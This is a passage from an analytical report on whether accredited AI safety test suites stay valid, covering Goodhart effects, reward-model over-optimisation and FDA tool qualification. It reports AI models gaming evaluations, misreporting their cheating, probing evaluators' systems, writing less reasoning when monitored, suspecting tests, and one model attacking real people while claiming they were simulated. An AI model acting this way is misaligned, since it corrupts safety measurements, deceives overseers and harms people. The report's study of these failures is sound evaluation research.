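Under the fixed budget, a fifth of the work moves to test-specific fixes. The score rises by nearly 80%, but the assistant becomes about 11% less safe. In this version of the model, any reward for the score reduces real safety because all the work went into real safety before the reward was introduced. If a developer had been doing no safety work, the reward would have none to displace.

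Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that if an essential part of a job can't be measured and competes for effort with a part that can, it may be best to pay a fixed wage and not reward measured performance. For accreditation, this would mean using the suite only as a source of information and tying no contracts to it. The case for doing so is weaker here than in their model because real safety work also raises the score. They also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A company that kept its test-preparation staff apart from the team handling misuse reports would come closer to the case where the two tasks don't compete for effort.

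Real developers are probably somewhere in between. Experienced safety researchers are hard to hire in a month but not in two years, so I expect displacement to be worst just before a deadline.

A pass mark also concentrates the incentive to improve on companies that narrowly miss it. A company whose assistant gives 7 unsafe answers has a strong reason to find three more points somewhere. One whose assistant gives 2 gains little from improving further, and one with 60 may give up. A leaderboard spreads the incentive more widely. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models how developers divide resources among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. In data from the comparison site LM Arena and the model marketplace OpenRouter, developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors, though they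 kept their own strengths.

### Telling the two cases apart

The score rises in both cases, so an authority needs another measurement to tell them apart. The most direct is a review of real conversations from before and after accreditation. If the model gives usable help with violent crime less often, but the drop is smaller than the score suggests, test-specific work is probably not displacing safety work. If the model gives such help more often while the score improves, displacement is probably occurring.

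The authority could also look at safety work that the suite doesn't reward but the same staff would do, such as refusing requests for help with fraud or handling chats in Spanish. If the budget is fixed, this work should get worse. Staffing records would help too, because total spending on safety goes up if the costs are separate. AI systems change quickly for other reasons, so all of these comparisons need a group of developers who aren't seeking accreditation, or at least a trend from before accreditation began.

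*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a related comparison for capabilities. It classes a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading AI company has published a result on it, and estimates each model's capability separately from these benchmarks and from the rest. It then compares the gap between the two estimates with the gaps from random splits of the benchmarks, and finds no statistically significant sign that developers were optimising for the first group or choosing which results to publish. A significant difference would have suggested inflated scores, but it wouldn't have shown which kind of effort was responsible. Showing that would require knowing whether results on the other benchmarks had improved more slowly than before.

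### Experiments with reward models

A training algorithm, like a company, can over-optimise a measure. Developers who train chat assistants on human feedback usually can't ask a person to rate every answer, so they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised against a proxy, a stand-in for the real goal, before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Most experiments optimised a language model with 1.2 billion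 parameters against one of the proxies, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training makes the language model more likely to write answers that the proxy scores highly.

The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it started with:

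- best-of-*n*: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the gold score fall less. A language model five times the size did not over-optimise more, though they tried only two sizes.

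Luck alone can't explain the fall, because in the regressional formula a better score always means better expected quality, just by less than it appears. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal effect. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

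These models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model's preferences were only a substitute for people's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that performance grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, optimising harder gains nothing without more data. And because of the logarithm and the square root, doubling that ceiling would mean raising M to its fourth power.

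### When optimising a proxy helps and when it harms

This fall in true performance is not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in a large set of small simulated tasks, including grid mazes. True performance peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The researchers also devised a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall, although it can end training before the agent has learned all it usefully could.

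According to later theory, much of the difference depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. An outstanding score still indicates outstanding quality if such errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution. If they are fairly common (a "heavy tail"), the score is more likely to come from a very large error than from outstanding quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can safely be when a measure's errors have a heavy tail. With a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal, accepting fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors allow much stricter selection at the same correlation.

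Memorisation could produce errors of this kind in the violent-crime suite. Suppose 2% of assistants have seen the hidden prompts and refuse all of them, but have a true failure rate of 3% on other prompts. The other 98% haven't seen the prompts and have a true failure rate of 0.5%. Each of these has only about a 0.24% chance of passing all 1,200 prompts, so roughly 89% of perfect scores belong to assistants that memorised the test. The average true failure rate among perfect scorers is therefore about 2.7%, compared with 0.5% among assistants with 6 failures, and a perfect score predicts a higher failure rate than any other score. If some assistants that hadn't seen the prompts had true failure rates close to zero, a perfect score would be much better evidence of safety, but the authority still couldn't tell them from the memorisers by score alone.

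A suite that no longer ranks the best assistants correctly may still be leading developers to improve their assistants. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that when quality and error are both normally distributed, and quality varies more than error, selecting for higher scores keeps raising quality even though the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers fades towards zero. They call this the benign case.

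It is less clear which case applies to real systems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, training can reach an arbitrarily high reward with no gain in usefulness, even under the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to have light tails, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

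Smaller errors can also do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a bad answer gets a mediocre reward, training may stall around that answer for a while. A judge that gives partial credit for "only a vague hint" could cause this.

Whether a test stays meaningful also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, an imperfect reward can improve results while an agent's capabilities are limited but lead to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. That threshold depends on how much information the reward carries about what people want. A suite that worked well for one generation of assistants might therefore need checking again for the next, even if its prompts are unchanged.

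### Why a model can game a test without intending to

A model can end up gaming a test without anyone deciding that it should. When a company games a test, somebody decides to do it, so there may be emails, invoices for leaked prompts or an uneasy employee, and the threat of a fine may deter people.

Suppose the company is honest. It writes its own training prompts about violent crime and grades the answers with an ordinary AI judge, which happens to be lenient towards answers that open with an apology. Early in training, a few harmful answers open this way by chance, and the judge passes them. Each round of training makes such answers more common, until the assistant apologises and then gives the harmful help. If the suite's judge has the same weakness, the assistant will also pass the suite. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the model doesn't need to know about the test.

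Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents by assuming that an agent behaves "as if" it were dividing a fixed budget of effort among the qualities of its work, whether or not it has any such aim. They prove that unmeasured qualities get no more effort than the ideal division would give them, and usually less. Those qualities could still improve over time if the budget grew. They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has, because tools interact. If every pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools create at least 55 and 20 tools create at least 210, so testing would have to expand just as quickly to keep up.

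Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, observed this effect in an experiment. Three leading models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them faster. After each round, the software kept a new version only if it ran faster on a set of measured settings. No one told the models to game the test. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on those settings, 16 did not show a similar gain on a setting Gallego had held back. Two of the 16 were harmless, because the held-back setting left no room for improvement. Most of the others treated the measured settings as special cases, and two gave wrong results outside them.

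In some cases the model clearly knew what it was tuning for, and in one it called the measured setting "the benchmark case". But in another, Claude Opus 4.7 made a program twice as fast on the measured settings and about three times slower in a mode that the feedback never covered. Its written reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned that mode, and the feedback gave it no reason to.

Gallego also proves that a score can become inflated even if a developer learns only whether each new version beat the last. After *k* such answers from a test with N items, the inflation can be on the order of √(k/N). So even a pass or fail result gives the developer some information about the test, and that information accumulates with every attempt.

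A ban on cheating deters only people who know they are cheating. An authority's investigator could interview everyone at the honest company and find nothing wrong. Finding the problem requires testing the assistant on something its training never rewarded, for instance by having people read its apologetic answers to the end. If the company does this itself, finds the harmful instructions and applies for accreditation anyway, it is knowingly gaming the test.

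## Do AI developers and models pass tests without gaining the tested property?

A company acting in good faith can still produce an assistant that passes the violent-crime suite but helps criminals. Researchers have looked for this kind of gap in real tests, mostly of capability. Capability scores can be too high because the model has seen the questions, because its developer published only the best of many results, or because the model found a loophole. In safety tests, another worry is that the model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

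### Old questions and new ones

To check for contamination, researchers write new questions that match a public benchmark and see whether models do worse on them. If the two sets are equally hard, lower scores on the new set suggest that the models learned the old questions or that developers tuned the models for them.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared models' accuracy on public and new maths problems. The public set was GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school maths problems. For the new set, GSM1k, people wrote about 1,200 problems without help from AI, and the researchers matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on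 them at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed very little drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the benchmark.

*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applies the method to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The researchers call their new set a retro-holdout because they wrote it years later to stand in for questions that TruthfulQA's creators could have held back. They first ran four tests for differences between the new questions and the old. They then compared 20 models on both sets, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public one. Scores were substantially inflated for all three of the models that an earlier study had tested on how often they could reproduce benchmark text exactly.

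Developers have often reported TruthfulQA as a safety result, so this is the closest thing to a contamination study of a safety suite, though it is only a loose match. The new questions cover only TruthfulQA's misconceptions category, where a model mainly needs to know that a popular belief is false. Memorising such answers is also different from learning to refuse a particular set of requests.

Both studies are now old, and current models solve school maths problems easily. The problem has since partly moved from training to the test itself, because agents with internet access can look up answers. *Background*, part of a 2025 account by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, reports that Scale AI caught models doing this. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Writing a new suite doesn't prevent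 this if somebody posts its answers online before the test.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing many versions of a model without disclosing most of them. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few large companies were privately testing many unreleased variants, and that the Arena did not require them to publish every result. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. If those variants were equally good, testing that many would be enough to lift the best score by about two standard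 errors through luck alone. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

Testing on the Arena also gave these companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helps, they trained models on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts that resembles the Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

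LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* mostly disputes the size of the effect. It says the claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%. LMArena adds that even this small advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It also says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. Finally, it argues that ArenaHard is no substitute for the Arena because an AI judge scores it.

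Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its product. LMArena has the stronger argument about lucky scores, since new votes do correct a lucky start. But they don't correct the score of a model that its developer has tuned to the tastes of Arena voters, because the new voters share those tastes. An earlier reply from LMArena disappointed the blogger Simon Willison because the public loses useful information about how good vendors are at building models if vendors can withdraw dozens of weaker results unseen.

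LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release if the provider had tested more than 10 variants at once. A suite of fixed prompts has no similar source of new evidence.

The Arena measures which answers people prefer, and no comparable count of unreported runs exists for a safety suite. Even an outside evaluator may need the developer's consent to publish its results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before releasing its findings on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

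### Models that cheat during a test

CAISI searched the logs of its own past evaluations for cheating by agents. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the results, define evaluation cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended job. The definition doesn't depend on what the model understood or intended, because an accidental shortcut undermines the measurement just as much.

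CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so three AI models reviewed each one, using a list of known tricks for that benchmark and a description of the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection if the average was at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs, at least | Models involved |
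| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench: 40 hacking puzzles | Found published solutions online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified: 498 software bugs | Read a later version of the code, with the bug already fixed | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version: 15 security flaws | Caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

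Averaging over models makes some of these rates look lower than they were for individual models. All five cases in the third row came from o4-mini, and they make up 1% of its tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem. CAISI found that failed attempts were far more common than successes. For example, every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded.

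CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI then changed its tests. Coding tests now run offline, and security tests allow internet access only for installing software and visiting approved sites. The old rules for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up anything more about a flaw, which was too strict because human researchers routinely download a program's source code. The rules were also too loose, because they never stated that a model had to use that flaw. The new rules allow the download, forbid looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks, and state that achieving the required effect without using the flaw counts as a failure. CAISI advises testers to enforce such rules, with an AI judge if necessary, because otherwise a model gains by ignoring them.

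At these rates, cheating would hardly affect most scores, but it had a much larger effect on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
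| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. If the rule for interpreting the score does not cover cheating, the tester could choose among the numbers after seeing the results.

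The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models tried to cheat, rather than whether they succeeded. In tests where models had to find hidden text by hacking a simulated system, all five models tried to break the rules or go outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor found the attempts. AISI reviews the logs by hand before publishing a capability score and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

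When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

It's unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no trend across its five models. But researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose work CAISI cites, made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. A model can pass such a task only by cheating, so the count doesn't depend on a monitor noticing. Most tasks do have an honest solution, though, and the result may not hold for them. How developers train their models probably matters a great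 deal. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports December 2026 figures from the security company Gray Swan, which tested whether models pursue a score instead of the task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Nearly all of this concerns capability, and the effect on a safety claim depends on what a high score means. In a test of dangerous hacking skill, cheating makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it works against a developer who claims that the model lacks the skill. The concern for that claim is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The violent-crime suite gives the assistant no tools and no answers to look up, so the closest thing to cheating would be a reply that satisfies the judge but still helps the criminal. CAISI's method of comparing the full record with the intended solution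 would help to find such replies.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's pre-release tests suggest that many new models now routinely consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. According to the commentator thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

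The 96% measures what the model considered and doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. A careful person may wonder whether a strange email is a security drill and still handle it as they would a real attack.

Comparing the 96% of runs in which the model showed suspicion with the other 4% would be of limited use. If the company's assistant showed suspicion at the same rate on the violent-crime suite, only 48 of the 1,200 runs would be free of it. Even if none of those 48 produced usable help, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6%, far too high to support a claim of 1 in 100. The two groups of runs would also differ in other ways. Blunt, artificial prompts probably arouse more suspicion and are also easier to refuse, so the prompts alone could explain a lower failure rate in the runs with suspicion.

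A tester also can't assume that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested just because it hasn't written that down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous limit among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Noticing a test seems easy compared with solving such problems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

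To show that a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour, a tester has to vary the suspicion and hold the task constant. One way is to give the model the same requests with and without signs of a test, assigning the signs at random. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports AISI's July 2025 complaint that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, lacked control conditions like these. Another way is to weaken the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and see whether the model misbehaves more. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this kind of work, because some evaluation awareness never appears in the written reasoning. A tester can also compare the test with matching cases from real use.

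凤凰网 reports that some OpenAI agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching, although writing less isn't the same as doing less harm. Anthropic's 2026 risk report found that its models recognised evaluations in some scenarios and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

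The most relevant result for safety suites comes from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which describes a comparison of test cases with similar cases from real use. The comparison looked at whether models respected warnings, particularly models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, although one would expect them to behave better when tested. OpenAI suspects that the gap depends partly on what a model infers about the test's purpose. For example, a model that infers it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning to finish the job. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the gap was or how well the ranking held.

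Evaluation awareness can therefore make a safety score too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. I worry more about the optimistic error, because nobody is likely to complain about a good score, and a model that was both deceptive and good at spotting tests would produce one. Redwood Research suggests measuring the abilities that would let a model evade detection, and trusting the model's good results less as those abilities grow.

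When a model suspects a test, its bad behaviour is easier to interpret than its good behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, if a company's assistant gave a workable poisoning plan, the company could not excuse it by saying that the assistant suspected a test.

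### When rankings survive and pass marks don't

The best evidence that heavily used tests can stay informative predates today's chatbots. For most of a decade, researchers taught computers to classify photographs from a collection called ImageNet and measured progress on the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but they ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images went with larger gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use of the old ones had done little damage.

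Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, while a second set, which the organisers used only once, decided the final ranking. Scores on the two sets were usually close, with little sign of substantial overfitting. The tendency that Goodhart described was also weak on GSM1k, where leading models' scores dropped only slightly, and in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which found no detectable inflation.

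This is fairly reassuring for comparing assistants, and OpenAI's result suggests that it may carry over to some safety behaviour. But a pass mark also requires accurate failure rates. Suppose every assistant failed twice as often on fresh prompts as on the violent-crime suite. Their ranking would stay the same, but an assistant that failed 0.6% of the time on the suite would fail 1.2% of the time on fresh prompts, and the claim that it fails fewer than 1 in 100 times would be false. A drop of the size that Recht and colleagues found could leave a leaderboard's order unchanged but make every certificate based on its scores wrong.

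The incentives were different too. Kaggle's entrants knew that the prizes depended on hidden data, so tuning too closely to the visible data would only have hurt them. A developer who wins a contract by passing an accredited suite may never face a second test. Image classifiers also can't search the web for answers or detect that they are being tested, as some newer AI models can.

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent study for a refusal suite, with matched new prompts and models whose developers had a reason to prepare for the old ones. Such a study would be harder than GSM1k because failures are rare. With about 1,200 maths problems in each set, a drop of 8 points stands out. But an assistant that failed on 0.5% of 1,200 old prompts and 1% of 1,200 new ones would fail about 6 times and 12 times, a difference that could easily be chance. A study would need about 4,700 prompts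 in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. Pooling several assistants would reduce the number, but by less than if their failures were independent, because assistants tend to fail on the same prompts.

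## What happened when other fields gave safety tests official standing?

AI has no well-documented case of a safety suite that gained official standing and was then independently checked to see whether its scores were still valid. Medicine, toxicology and the car industry have dealt with this problem for decades. Medical and chemical regulators have procedures for recognising a test for a stated purpose, and records of how long that takes. Car tests give better evidence of how manufacturers respond once a result matters to them.

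### How the FDA qualifies tools for testing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medical devices, such as heart pumps. Companies support their applications with measurements, and FDA reviewers used to judge the measurement method anew in each application. Since 2017, a voluntary programme has let the FDA judge a method once. A developer submits a tool, such as a questionnaire, computer model or dataset. If the FDA qualifies it, any manufacturer can use it for the stated purpose without defending it again. This programme is probably the closest existing equivalent to accrediting an AI evaluation suite.

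The FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) describes two phases of qualification. In the first, the developer proposes a context of use, which has to cover what the tool measures, who uses it and how, when in a device's development they use it, and where it stops being reliable. The developer also proposes performance criteria, the thresholds for meeting them, and a plan for collecting the evidence. For the violent-crime suite, one threshold might be that the judge misses at most 8% of unsafe answers. The FDA aims to accept or reject a proposal in about 90 days.

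In the second phase, the developer carries out the plan and submits the results. The evidence varies by tool, but it should cover accuracy and precision and include several studies showing that the measurement is related to the outcome of interest. A tool meant for many kinds of device may need more evidence than a tool meant for one. Reviewers then weigh the advantages of using the tool against how often it is likely to mislead them and how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the tool does not meet its thresholds, the FDA can refuse it or suggest a narrower context of use.

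Agreeing on thresholds before seeing the results improves on the validation file sketched earlier for the violent-crime suite, which records evidence but doesn't specify what evidence would have been too weak. Without a threshold set in advance, an owner who sees a 5% miss rate can decide afterward that it is acceptable.

The FDA publishes a summary for each qualified tool, covering the evidence, the context of use, and the tool's advantages and limitations. FDA reviewers should then accept the tool for that use, though they still judge each device on all the evidence. Manufacturers don't have to use a qualified tool, and the FDA can qualify more than one for the same purpose. The FDA also warns developers not to let anyone mistake a tool's qualification for approval of a product. It may re-evaluate a tool if the basis for qualifying it changes, but the guidance sets no expiry date for qualification.

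The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* lists 21 tools qualified between October 2017 and February 2026, or about five every two years. Eight assess how patients feel or function, mostly through questionnaires, and nine are laboratory or computer models. The closest to an AI test suite is the Lethal Arrhythmia Database from the University of California San Francisco, which the device consultant Ran Chen describes as a reference set of heart recordings for evaluating algorithms that detect dangerous rhythms. In *FDA Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, Chen (2026) estimates that both phases of qualification usually take 12 to 24 months. The FDA's own target covers only the first phase.

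The FDA encourages owners to make qualified tools available to every manufacturer, but its guidance doesn't discuss what happens if a manufacturer tunes a product to the tool. This hardly matters for most of the tools on the list. The manufacturer of a heart pump, for example, would find it hard to improve patients' answers to a questionnaire without helping the patients. It is much easier for a developer to train an algorithm on the dataset used to test it.

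### Biomarkers and the twelve-year case of bone density

A separate FDA programme qualifies biomarkers for drug development. A biomarker is a measurable characteristic, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. The FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* describes three stages. A letter of intent sets out the need, the biomarker and its context of use. A qualification plan summarises what researchers already know and how they will fill the gaps. The FDA then bases its decision on a full package containing all the evidence.

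When the FDA qualifies a biomarker, it leaves open how to measure it. A drug company can use a different laboratory test if it shows that the test measures the biomarker about as well as the original did. An authority that copied this for AI would recognise a measure such as "the rate of usable help on requests that fit this written description". Any testing body could then write its own prompts if it showed that they gave comparable results.

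The programme is slow. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, calculated the median time for each step from the FDA's public database:

| Step | Median time | Against the FDA's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 6 months | Twice as long |
| Developer writes the qualification plan | 32 months | No target |
| FDA reviews the plan | 14 months | 7 months longer |

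The medians add up to more than four years before the final package, though this is only a rough figure because they come from different groups of projects. By July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 projects into the programme. Thirty were still at the first stage, and eight biomarkers had qualified, none of them since 2018. Three more qualified in November and December 2025, bringing the total to the 11 that the FDA (2026) reported in February. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* reports that the European Medicines Agency qualified a similar number, nine in more than a decade from 2008.

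Drug companies still use biomarkers even though few have been qualified. Many companies instead get a biomarker accepted within the review of a single drug, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program*. The advocacy group, whose staff also wrote the study of delays, wants more money and clearer deadlines for the programme. FDA staff have blamed some of the delays on experts in other divisions being unavailable, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*.

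One of the three new biomarkers stands in for a harm, as a safety suite's score does. The obvious way to test an osteoporosis drug is to count bone fractures, but these are infrequent, so such a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and can cost more than $500 million. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted a substitute, the percentage change in hip bone mineral density after 24 months. Companies can use it in late-stage trials of treatments for post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

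Regulators had been wary of relying on bone density since the failure of fluoride. Fluoride raised density more than other drugs did, and *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention* recounts that eight European regulators had approved it before a clinical trial cast doubt on its effect on fractures. In that four-year trial of 202 women, fluoride increased the density of the lower spine by 35% compared with placebo. The women taking fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures against 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could be chance, and three times as many fractures elsewhere (72 against 24). *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled the research and also found denser spines but no reduction in spinal fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making the bone denser but more brittle.

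Denser bones usually break less, but that correlation doesn't show that raising density by any available means will prevent fractures, which is Goodhart's law in its causal form. The evidence for the 2025 qualification therefore included comparisons of treatments as well as people. *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) used individual data on 122,235 participants in 22 placebo-controlled trials to compare each trial's gain in hip density with its drop in fractures. In the 14 or 15 trials with 24-month measurements, the gain in density accounted for 73% of the variation in how well treatments prevented spinal fractures, but only 41% for hip fractures. The hip figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 65%. A drug had to raise density by 1.4% relative to placebo before one could predict a significant reduction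 in spinal fractures, and by 3.1% for hip fractures.

AI evaluators could copy this design by collecting many changes that developers have made to assistants, such as new training data or a new filter, and checking whether the changes that improved the score on the violent-crime suite also reduced usable help in real conversations. The validation file only compares the suite with real use for two assistants at one moment, so it can't show whether the next method of raising the score will also reduce usable help or, like fluoride, improve only the measurement.

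Qualifying bone density as a trial endpoint took twelve years, although doctors had measured it routinely since the 1980s and the trials were already complete. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that wants to speed up the process, describes the case in *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*. A group of academics started in 2013 with about $2 million in total and spent years finding old trial data and negotiating with the companies that held it. They sent the FDA their letter of intent in 2018. Companies had little reason to pay for the work, because every competitor would be free to use the result. In July 2025 the FDA let one company use bone density as the main measure in its trial before the qualification decision, which IFP thinks defeats the purpose of the programme.

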